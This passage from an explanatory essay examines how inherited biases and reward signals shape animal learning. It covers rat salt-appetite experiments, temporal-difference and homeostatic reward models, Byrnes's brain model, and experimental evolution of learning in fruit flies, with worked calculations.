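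It is less clear what the monkeys inherit. People tend to fear animals they consider slimy, fast or unpredictable, but the toys were none of these, and the monkeys had no experience that could have linked a snake's shape with those qualities. Perhaps some feature of the shape is enough. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) later proposed a specialised fear system, centred on the amygdala deep in the brain, that responds most readily to threats that recurred during evolution. There is little evidence that crocodiles were such a threat to rhesus monkeys, as Cook and Mineka admit, and the observers may have reacted to the toy crocodile because it looked somewhat like a snake.

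The edited tapes also have a limitation, because all the frightened behaviour on them was originally a reaction to snakes. If monkeys react to snakes distinctively, for example in how they stare, that behaviour might have matched a snake or crocodile better than a flower or rabbit. Cook and Mineka report that monkeys show similar fear behaviour towards snakes and crocodiles, but a film of monkeys frightened by something quite different, edited in the same way, would be a good check.

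### Instinct as a strong bias

The computer scientist Peter Turney offers a way to compare these cases with behaviour that needs no learning. Any set of observations fits many possible conclusions, so a learner needs something besides the data to choose one. Machine learning researchers call all such factors the learner's *bias*. The word implies no fault, since a learner without bias could not draw any conclusion beyond what it had already seen. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* suggests that instinct corresponds to a strong bias and learning to a weak one.

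The strength of a bias here means how much it narrows the choice of conclusions. An *exclusive* bias rules some conclusions out, while a *preferential* bias only favours some over others. One can measure the strength of a preferential bias by how many examples it takes to overcome it.

Probability theory gives a simple way to put numbers on this. Suppose a learner starts out believing that explanation A is K times as likely as explanation B, and then has a series of experiences, each of which is L times as likely if B is true. After n experiences, the odds in favour of A are

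K / Lⁿ

The learner is undecided when Lⁿ = K, which gives n = log K / log L. If L is 3, a bias of 9 to 1 takes two experiences to cancel, and a bias of 729 to 1 takes six. If the learner gives B zero probability, no amount of experience will change its mind. Its behaviour then looks like instinct, because the animal ends up behaving the same way whatever happens to it.

By this measure, most of the biases in this section are preferential. Chicks will follow a box if there is no hen, and white-crowned sparrows can learn a finch's song from a live finch. Rats can even learn to avoid a taste that comes before a shock, although Domjan stresses that the experiments showing this used very different conditions from the original comparison.

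Turney separates the strength of a bias from its correctness, which is whether it allows the learner to reach the right answer. A strong, correct bias is best because it speeds up learning and makes coincidences less likely to mislead the learner. A rat that falls ill has seen and heard thousands of things in the preceding hours, and it would need many illnesses to find the cause if it gave them all equal weight. But a strong bias that is wrong does more harm than a weak one. No bias is correct everywhere, since any bias that suits one environment does badly in another.

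I find Turney's continuum useful for thinking about how experience relates to behaviour, with two reservations. First, the same animal can have biases of different strengths. The rat is strongly biased towards blaming a taste for its illness, but it has to be open-minded about which taste. Second, two animals could need the same amount of experience for different reasons. What the deafened sparrows inherited about the number of parts in a song may depend on circuits that have little in common with those that memorise a tutor's song. The continuum describes how much the outcome depends on experience, and leaves open whether the brain uses one process or several.

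### Good learning with the wrong content

Guided learning fails when the mechanism works normally but the environment supplies the wrong content. The goslings that followed the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz learned the features of the large moving thing they saw after hatching, as their ancestors had done, but they saw Lorenz instead of their mother.

Taste aversion can go wrong in the same way. In the 1970s the psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that causes nausea. They were later less likely to choose it than children who had eaten it without such treatment. For most of human history, the last unfamiliar food a person ate before feeling sick was a likely cause. The bias towards blaming that food is strong enough that adults can develop these aversions even when they know the drug made them sick.

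Unlike the jewel beetle's attraction to bottles, these mistakes are learned rather than inherited. If a goose raises the next clutch of eggs, those goslings will follow a goose, without any change through selection. But the mistake can be hard to undo in an individual, especially once a sensitive period has passed.

Early experience helps many birds learn what a mate should look like, and this learning can go wrong when another species raises them. From 1975, conservationists placed the eggs of whooping cranes, which had nearly died out, in the nests of sandhill cranes in Idaho. The foster parents raised the chicks successfully and led them on migration, but the young birds failed to pair with other whooping cranes when they matured. In later programmes, keepers who raised whooping cranes by hand wore loose white costumes and fed the chicks with a puppet shaped like an adult crane's head.

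## Evolved goals and learned strategies

The foster-reared cranes had inherited a way of learning what a mate looks like, which fixed what they learned about and roughly when. Selection can leave much more to learning. Inherited circuits can score what happens to an animal as good or bad, while the animal learns which actions lead to good outcomes. A rat's genes can't contain directions to a particular larder, but a rat that likes sweet tastes can learn the route.

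### How a score becomes a strategy

Most of the actions that lead to food do not produce it immediately. A rat may take several turns before it reaches the larder, and it has to learn that the early turns were good ones too. In the 1980s the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed a method for this, called *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward usually follows each situation, and corrects it at every step:

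V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, or state, and s′ is the next one. V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total reward to come after s, and r is the reward it receives on the way to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect.

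Suppose a rat walks along a passage into a chamber where it has often eaten. Its estimate is 10 for the chamber and 2 for the passage. The passage has no food, so r is 0. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the estimate for the passage rises to 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7. After many trips it approaches 9, and the estimates for places that lead to the passage start to rise too. The rat can then find its way to the chamber by moving towards places with higher estimates, although it has eaten only in the chamber.

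In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that signal to much of the forebrain. The cells fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light instead, and their firing dropped if the juice didn't come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that a signal of prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, should follow this pattern.

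The rule does not determine what counts as reward. In an animal, what counts as reward depends mainly on the inherited part of r, so selection can change behaviour by changing r. Cats, for example, have a broken version of a gene for the sweet receptor, and sweetness does not reward them however well they learn. Selection can also change the learning machinery, including α, γ and which situations the brain can tell apart.

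### Reward as the repair of a deficit

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so r has to depend on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for this. They describe the body by a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value called its set point. The animal's *drive* is its distance from the ideal:

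D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the present state of the body, h₁ and h₂ are the present values of two such quantities, and h₁* and h₂* are their set points. The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from the ideal. If something the animal eats or does changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4, m = 2 and only one quantity away from its set point, drive is the square of that quantity's distance from the set point. A meal that supplies 2 units of food is then worth 100 − 64 = 36 to an animal that is 10 units short, but only 16 − 4 = 12 to one that is 4 units short. For an animal already at its set point, the same meal is worth 0 − 4 = −4, which makes it a punishment. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the animal that is 4 units short of food is also 10 units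 short of water, the meal's value drops from 12 to about 1.2, because thirst accounts for nearly all of its drive.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel out. Suppose an animal's deficit goes from 4 to 10 and then down to 2. It loses 84 and gains 96, for a total of 12, the same as it would have gained by going straight from 4 to 2. With γ at 0.9, the detour is worth only −84 + 0.9 × 96 = 2.4, so the animal prefers the direct route. Staying close to the set points is therefore one reason for animals to prefer early rewards, though there are others, such as the chance of dying before a late reward arrives.

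The model also explains why animals act before anything is wrong. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simple thermostat could not do this, because it responds only once the temperature has changed.

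Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates K from taste and smell, because an animal cannot wait for digestion to learn how much a meal has helped it. They cite an experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key supplied water instead, by mouth for some birds and through a tube into the stomach for others. Birds that could taste the water switched to the yellow key, but those with the tube showed no interest in it. When birds received different proportions of their water by the two routes, they stopped pecking after the same total amount. Water therefore acted as a reward only when it passed through the mouth, but it satisfied thirst by either route.

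### Rats that wanted what had disgusted them

Salt is a useful test of how inherited scores and learned knowledge fit together, because the same taste can be disgusting or delicious depending on how much sodium is in the body. Laboratory rats normally get enough sodium in their food that they never run short. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested how rats would respond to a cue for unpleasantly salty water the first time they needed salt.

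The researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber with retractable levers. When one lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube delivered a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, straight into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

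After at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They all stayed within 8 cm of it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Most also made the licking movements that rats make when something tastes good, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them before.

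The injections had not simply made the rats more active or more attracted to levers in general, because the rats approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. When the researchers later delivered the salt solution, the rats reacted to it with pleasure. Several days afterwards, when their sodium was back to normal, their attraction to the salt lever partly reversed, even though they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the test day.

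Stored habits cannot explain this, because the rats' habit was to retreat from the lever. Neither can stored values learned by the temporal-difference rule. Suppose training had left the salt lever with a value of −5. The rule changes a value only through experience, and the rats had no experience of the lever between their last training session and the test, so its value should still have been −5 when the test began. During the test, the lever came with no reward or punishment, so its value could only have risen gradually towards zero. Treating "lever while short of sodium" as a separate situation from "lever" does not solve the problem, because the rats had never been in that situation. They should have had no stored value for it, and so should have been indifferent to the lever rather than eager.

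The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a very salty taste, as well as how unpleasant that taste had been. Their brains could then re-evaluate the taste when their bodies were short of sodium. The rats had no chance to learn that salt becomes good when sodium is low, so they almost certainly inherited this preference. They learned the link between the lever and salt, since their ancestors had never encountered retractable levers.

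*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, published by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues in 2009, had described such a process. One version of the model adds a term, log κ, to the learned value of a cue, where κ depends on the animal's present state. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the value doesn't change. If sodium deficiency raises log κ to 8, a learned value of −5 becomes +3. Multiplying the learned value by κ would not work, because κ is positive and the result would still be negative. Something must still make κ rise for the salt lever and not for the others, and this depends on the rat's memory of what each lever predicts.

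Other experiments limit how far the result extends. In some earlier studies, rats newly short of sodium did not work harder at an action that had once brought them salt until they had tasted salt while short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue in front of them, which could itself become attractive. They also acknowledge that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive. Training a group with the salt lever alone would test this.

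Evidence from the brain also suggests that need changes the reward itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty taste normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons to below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* presents a model that accounts for such responses by combining ordinary reward learning with a drive like Keramati and Gutkin's. These findings concern salt that the rat is tasting, so they do not explain how the lever became attractive beforehand.

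### Why the best reward is not fitness

Reproductive success itself would make a poor inherited reward. No sense organ detects it, and a young animal needs to learn what to eat long before it has any offspring. A reward that came only with the birth of young would arrive too late and too rarely to teach the animal much.

Animals also find some things rewarding that satisfy no obvious bodily need. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces rather than eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, and the chance to explore keeps motivating animals when it is no longer paired with food. These findings count against psychologists' earlier explanation of curiosity as a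 habit that animals learn because exploring leads to food.

Singh and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a mathematical problem. Given a learner with particular abilities, and a range of environments in which it might find itself, which reward function would lead it to the greatest fitness? They write the answer, in slightly simplified form, as

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which the learner uses a reward function r in an environment drawn at random from the range. F(h) is the learner's fitness in that lifetime, E means the average over many such lifetimes, and argmax means the r that makes this average largest. The learner never sees F and tries only to collect as much reward from r as it can.

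If fitness is one of the rewards available, the best reward does at least as well as fitness, by definition. The researchers used simulations to test whether it could do better. In one of them, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could detect it only when standing on the same square. Whenever the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten.

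The bird learned how its world worked and planned its actions accordingly, but it wrongly assumed that what it could observe at any moment was all it needed to know. The researchers gave it a reward of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action on the same square. The second part rewards the bird for doing something it has not done lately. The researchers then searched for the weights β₁ and β₂ that led to the most worms.

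| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It expected to find worms where it had found them before, but the next worm would be somewhere else, and the bird usually got stuck. Rewarding novelty made it visit each corridor in turn. It still needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would have had little reason to eat the worms it found.

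In a second simulation, the learner had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function gave a slightly higher reward for the moment of opening a box than for most other states in which the learner was hungry. The learner therefore "played" with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it knew where they were and how to reach them. The inherited reward could encourage opening boxes because the learner needed to do this in every life, but the learner had to find the route itself because the boxes' positions varied from one life to another.

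These rewards help because the learner is limited. A bird that could remember which corridors it had just searched, and reason correctly about them, would not need a special reward for novelty. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, that a creature that fully understood the world would do best to want only descendants. Singh and colleagues also found their rewards by computer search, through 54,000 possibilities in the case of the boxes. Natural selection is a different kind of search and might produce worse rewards.

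*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) used simulated natural selection to search for the inherited weights of creatures with two neural networks each. The evaluation network turned whatever the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The action network chose what to do, and its weights changed with learning. The creature became more likely to repeat an action in similar situations if the evaluation rose afterward, and less likely if it fell.

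Nobody specified which situations the creatures should find good. Those whose evaluations led them to learn useful behaviour tended to survive and reproduce, passing on their evaluation networks with some variation. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. This supports the suggestion in *Learning and evolution* that selection can turn sensory information, which directly indicates very little about fitness, into a signal that an individual can learn from. However, the creatures lived in a very simple world, where a small network could score most of what mattered.

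### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes bases his model of the whole brain on the division between inherited scores and learned actions. He assigns the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia to a *learning subsystem*, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. In his account, this subsystem's general layout and ways of learning are inherited, but its outputs start out useless and become useful through learning. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that selection has shaped for particular jobs. Some of these produce behaviour directly, such as a mouse's flight from a looming shape. Others supply the rewards and corrections that train the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a human might therefore have broadly similar learning machinery but learn very different things, because their steering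 subsystems reward different things.

Inherited circuits can't access what the cortex has learned, for much the same reason that Turner gives. To connect the two, Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict signals that the steering subsystem already receives. In the salt experiment, he suggests, taste circuits in the brainstem produced a signal whenever salt reached a rat's tongue, and the learning subsystem gradually came to predict that signal from the sight of the lever. The prediction then went to inherited circuits that also monitor sodium, and these assigned it a positive value once sodium was low. This accounts well for the rats' behaviour, but Byrnes proposed it after the experiment, so the result can't count as a test of his model.

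The main recent support comes from *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. It draws on atlases that sort mouse brain cells by which genes they use. Most of a mouse's neurons are in the learning regions, the cortex and cerebellum, which mostly repeat the same few neuron types with small variations. The greatest variety of types is in deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko argue that we should expect this pattern if the learning subsystem grows by adding copies of a general-purpose circuit, while the steering subsystem needs a special circuit for each inherited task. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea.

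The pattern fits Byrnes's model, but it also fits other explanations. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, swallowing, hormones and sleep, and might need many types of cell for this even if they had little to do with training the cortex. The cortex could also start out with useful structure despite its lack of variety. The brain scans of newborns described earlier showed organised connections in the cortex within the first week of life. Byrnes can count these as part of the inherited layout, but the more structure he includes in that layout, the harder it is to say what "learning from scratch" rules out.

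Other researchers support the idea. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, praises Byrnes's synthesis, and its author had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. But researchers have no agreed list of these signals. In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes writes that working out exactly what the innate drives are, and how they work, should be the top priority of neuroscience and psychology. It is also unclear how the brain chooses between conflicting drives. Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation*, say that the architecture responsible "remains mysterious".

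Social goals are the most conjectural part of the model, because the body has no receptor for a friend's respect as it does for salt. Byrnes argues that social drives must be separate from general intelligence, because some people plan and reason very well but care little about others. This is a good reason to think that intelligence doesn't produce concern for others by itself, but it doesn't show which circuits do, or how they detect that something social has happened.

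One social need now seems to have an inherited basis of the kind Byrnes has in mind. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported finding two groups of cells in the hypothalamus of mice, one active while a mouse was isolated and the other when it rejoined its companions. The cells helped control how strongly the mice sought company, and the mice needed touch to satisfy this need. Company can therefore work somewhat like food or water, with touch in the role of taste. But touch is a simple cue, so the finding is only weak evidence that guilt or a wish for status has a similar basis. A stronger test of Byrnes's idea would be to find inherited circuits that respond to some sign of approval, silence them in a young animal as it grows up, and see whether it fails to learn to value approval.

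### Reward without the benefit

An evolved goal is useful only as long as the things that trigger its reward also bring the benefit it evolved for. A capable learner tries many ways of getting the reward, and some of them may not bring the benefit. This can happen even when its learning works perfectly. The jewel beetles approached bottles because of a fixed response to a cue, whereas an animal with an evolved goal can discover or even invent new ways to get the reward without the benefit.

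Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but provides no energy, and rats will work for it anyway. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the animal overestimates how much the taste will reduce its hunger. Animals can correct some errors of this kind by learning that a particular flavour is not very filling. But their liking for sweetness does not depend entirely on what usually follows the taste, so learning may never remove the attraction.

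Keramati and Gutkin use a similar idea to explain overeating. They add a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the state of the body. In the earlier example, drive is the deficit squared and a meal supplies 2 units, so another meal increases the drive of an animal already x units above its set point by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4. If T is 20, the bonus outweighs this increase until x reaches 4. In their own simulation, an animal with ordinary food settled at its set point, while one with very palatable food settled above it. The researchers chose the bonus to produce overeating, so the simulation shows how overeating could happen but not that it happens this way in people.

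Chen and Macosko give processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media as human examples. Contraception is another, since it lets people have sex without reproducing. Chen and Macosko also mention caribou, which time their migration by day length and now arrive out of step with the plants they eat, because the plants respond to temperature. The caribou differ from the human examples because they are still following an old rule and have not learned a new way to get a reward. People had to learn a great deal of chemistry before they could refine sugar or make heroin, so their intelligence made these failures possible.

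The most direct way to get the signal is to produce it in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their own brains. The current did not benefit the rats' bodies, and rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty still pressed the lever. In a later experiment, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats only an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

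## When selection favours fixed behaviour or learning

The rats that starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation show that successful learning can be fatal. Any animal that can discover new ways to get a reward can discover one that kills it. Learning has other disadvantages too. Selection favours it when the benefits outweigh the disadvantages, which depends heavily on how the environment changes.

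### What learning costs

An animal that has to learn a skill is bad at it at first. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently, and some fledglings die because they are inexperienced at finding food. Frederic Mery cites both examples in a review of such disadvantages in his thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003). For some tasks, the first mistake is likely to be fatal. A mouse that had to learn from experience to flee from hawks would rarely survive long enough to learn.

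Learning also takes energy, since nerve cells need fuel to process and store information. An animal uses this energy only when it learns, but it has to build and maintain the necessary nerve tissue whether or not it learns anything. The energy and protein that go into a brain cannot also go into eggs, growth or the immune system.

The benefits of learning can still be large. *Associative Learning in Insects* (Hollis and Guillette, 2011) describes an experiment in which Reuven Dukas and Elizabeth Bernays gave young grasshoppers a choice between a good food and a poor one. The good food always had the same colour, taste and position for some grasshoppers, while for others these cues varied at random, so there was nothing to learn. The grasshoppers with consistent cues put on 15 per cent more fat and completed their last juvenile stage 7 per cent faster.

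### Change between generations, stability within a lifetime

The biologist David Stephens showed in 1991 that changing environments favour learning only when conditions differ between generations but stay much the same within a lifetime. For example, each generation of goslings has different mothers, but a gosling that learns which bird is its mother can rely on that for as long as it needs to follow her. If the environment never changes, selection can supply the right response and the animal has no need to learn it. If the environment changes so fast that past experience doesn't help predict current conditions, learning is useless too, and the animal does best with whatever response works most often.

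*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) presents a model based on two quantities. In a simplified version, an animal that always takes the same action chooses the best one with probability c, and an animal that follows its experience does so with probability r. Selection favours learning when r is greater than c.

Subtracting a cost k from the learner's success illustrates the effect of the costs described above. Learning then pays when

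r − k > c

Suppose an organism scores 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. If learning leads to the right choice 90 per cent of the time but lowers the average score by 0.1, the learner averages 0.8. Selection then favours learning over a fixed action that is right 60 per cent of the time, but not over one that is right 85 per cent of the time, even though the learner makes the right choice more often.

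The value of r depends on how long conditions last as well as on how good the animal's information is. Suppose the environment has two possible states, each with its own best action. The animal gets a cue that is right with probability q, and the state then stays the same until the animal acts with probability s. The animal makes the right choice if the cue was right and nothing changed, or if the cue was wrong and the state switched, so

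r = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

If q and s are both 0.95, r is about 0.9. If s is 0.5, r is 0.5 however good the cue is, and the better of the two fixed actions does at least as well. This is Stephens's point that learning has no advantage when the environment changes too quickly.

The number of times an animal can use what it learns also matters. If learning causes a one-time loss equal to K correct choices, and the animal then makes N choices, it should learn when N(r − c) > K. If r is 0.9 and K is 2, an animal needs at least 7 choices to make up the loss when c is 0.6, but more than 40 when c is 0.85. Other things being equal, short-lived animals should therefore learn less.

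Animals that don't learn can still inherit rules that respond to current conditions. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) compared foragers that learn how good their habitat is with foragers that follow genetically fixed rules for leaving a patch. A good inherited rule can work almost as well as learning. The simulated birds that responded only to their energy reserves, for example, survived almost as well as birds that learned. The best measure of c is therefore the success of the best inherited rule, rather than that of a single fixed action.

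Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models. Two models can therefore seem to disagree about whether change favours learning when they are describing different kinds of change.

### Breeding flies that learn

Comparing wild species is a weak test of these ideas, because nobody knows exactly how their ancestors' environments changed. Experiments on fruit flies are a more direct test, because the flies produce a new generation in two weeks and experimenters can decide what changes in their environment and how often.

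In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let flies lay eggs on orange-flavoured or pineapple-flavoured jelly. For the first three hours, one flavour contained quinine, which is bitter, and the flies laid less than 2 per cent of their eggs on it. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid after the second replacement on the flavour that had not been bitter. A fly that remembered which flavour to avoid would therefore leave more offspring.

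The bitter flavour alternated from one generation to the next, so a fixed preference for orange or pineapple would be right only half the time. The quinine, however, was a perfectly reliable cue for flies that could learn from it. In the model, c was about 0.5 and r could approach 1. Control populations went through the same alternation but never encountered quinine, so they had nothing to learn from.

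From about the 15th generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter hours earlier. They had evolved both faster learning and better memory. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 these changes gave the selected flies a 15 per cent advantage over the control flies under the conditions of the experiment.

Mery then used these flies to test whether the ability to learn has disadvantages. At generation 37, he put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain, so that he could tell the survivors apart by eye colour. With plenty of yeast to eat, larvae from the selected and control populations competed equally well against the white-eyed strain. When food was short, larvae from the selected populations did significantly worse than those from the control populations.

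Inbreeding in the small laboratory populations could have weakened the selected larvae, so Mery crossed different selected populations with one another and repeated the test. Crossing should have restored much of any vigour lost to inbreeding, but the result was almost the same. Better learning therefore seems to make the flies weaker as larvae, before they have to choose where to lay eggs, though the experiment does not show how. In a separate experiment, Mery found that using the ability has a drawback of its own. Flies given a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than flies that lived in similar conditions with nothing to learn.

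Learning also seems to trade off against lifespan. *Learning ability and longevity* reports that flies bred for better learning die sooner, and that flies bred for long life learn less well. These disadvantages help explain why wild flies have not already evolved the better learning that a few dozen generations in a laboratory can produce. But Mery's larvae were at a disadvantage only when food was scarce, so k is not fixed for a species.

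If the ability to learn has drawbacks, it should decline when animals no longer need it. The New York Times (2014) reported such a decline in an experiment by Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki. Male fruit flies normally search for females and fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy, the flies had become worse at learning. This fits the idea that males need to learn to compete for mates, although an ability can also decay through chance mutations once selection stops maintaining it.

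Mery and Kawecki's first experiment used only one pattern of change. Dunlap and Stephens used a similar method but varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how often the same choice was best. After 30 generations, learning had evolved under some combinations and been selected against under others. This is the best evidence that Stephens was right to divide change into different kinds, because the populations all belonged to the same species, lived in the same laboratory and differed only in the pattern of change.

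The same approach can also change what animals learn about. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, paired quinine with colours and odours, and separately varied how well each predicted where flies should lay their eggs. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable for their population. Selection can therefore produce the kind of bias that leads rats to associate illness with a taste. Researchers can no longer use these flies to study how such a bias works in the brain, because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it closed during the pandemic, according to its page on the *experimental evolution of cognition*.

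Hollis and Guillette object to the whole approach. If learning evolved only under particular patterns of change, some insects should be unable to learn, but researchers have found simple learning in every insect group they have studied closely. Even antlion larvae, which sit still and wait for prey, can learn. Hollis and Guillette suggest that any nervous system can form simple associations, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides this ability. They also suspect that the disadvantages of learning found in insects come from more complex abilities.

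The fly experiments are compatible with this view, since they began with flies that could already learn and changed how well or how readily they learned. On this view, the inequality r − k > c predicts how strongly an animal will rely on learning for a particular choice, and k is the extra burden of learning that thing well. The inequality would not explain how learning first evolved.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, also tested flies in a constant environment, where the same flavour was always the right one. The model predicts that selection should favour a fixed preference there, but the flies' learning ability still improved. One likely reason is that the model compares fully evolved strategies, while a population that has not yet evolved a strong preference for the right flavour can still benefit from learning, at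 least for a while.

### How long to go on sampling

An animal that learns must at some point stop gathering information and act on what it has. In 2011 the psychologist Willem Frankenhuis and the anthropologist Karthik Panchanathan modelled a young animal that must grow a body suited to one of two environments. At each step it can either sample another cue or grow towards one of the two forms. They found that animals should sample longest when cues are moderately informative.

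Bayes's rule shows why. Suppose both environments are equally likely, each cue is right with probability q, and the animal wants to be at least 95 per cent sure before it commits itself. If q is 0.95, one cue is enough. If q is 0.7, one kind of cue has to outnumber the other by four, which takes about nine cues on average. If q is 0.55, the lead has to be 15, which takes about 136 cues on average. An animal with time for only 20 samples should take one when cues are excellent and several when they are fair, but when cues are poor it would do better to ignore them and start growing.

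In Frankenhuis and Panchanathan's model, chance can also make animals with the same genes and the same environment turn out differently. One gets several cues that agree and commits early, while another gets mixed cues and keeps sampling.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a similar problem with simulated agents. Each agent chooses between two levers T times in its life. One lever always gives a reward of zero. The other gives an average reward of μ, which is fixed for an agent's whole life. Across lives, μ follows a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σp, so the uncertain lever is usually the worse choice. A large σp means that lives differ greatly. Individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σl, and when σl is large, an agent needs many pulls to learn which lever is better.

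If an agent tries the uncertain lever n times and then keeps to whichever seems better, it can expect to earn

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the average loss from n trials at −1 each. In the second term, μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ, P(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that the agent stays with the uncertain lever, and E means the average over possible lives.

The calculation is easiest when payments do not vary, because a single trial then reveals μ exactly. If σp is 1, the uncertain lever is better in about 16 per cent of lives, and knowing μ adds 0.083 on average to each later choice. The trial itself loses 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the agent lives for more than 13 choices. If σp is 0.5, the lever is better in only about 2 per cent of lives, and the agent needs more than 236 choices to make up the loss, so an agent with a lifetime of 100 choices should never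 try it.

When rewards vary a great deal, an agent may have good reason not to learn, even if the uncertain lever is often better, because finding out would take too much of its life. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that selection should fix behaviours that are too complex to learn in time, as well as behaviours that always work. This helps explain why a young warbler inherits its migratory direction. The best direction differs between populations, but a bird on its first autumn journey has no time to try several.

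Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks with a memory on the same task. Training adjusted each network's connections over many simulated lives. Within a life the connections stayed fixed, so the network could learn only by storing events in its memory. The networks behaved much as the mathematics predicted. Depending on σp, σl and the length of life, they either tried the uncertain lever and adapted or never touched it. Of 1,000 networks trained close to the boundary between these two outcomes, some explored and others never did, although all had faced the same range of lives.

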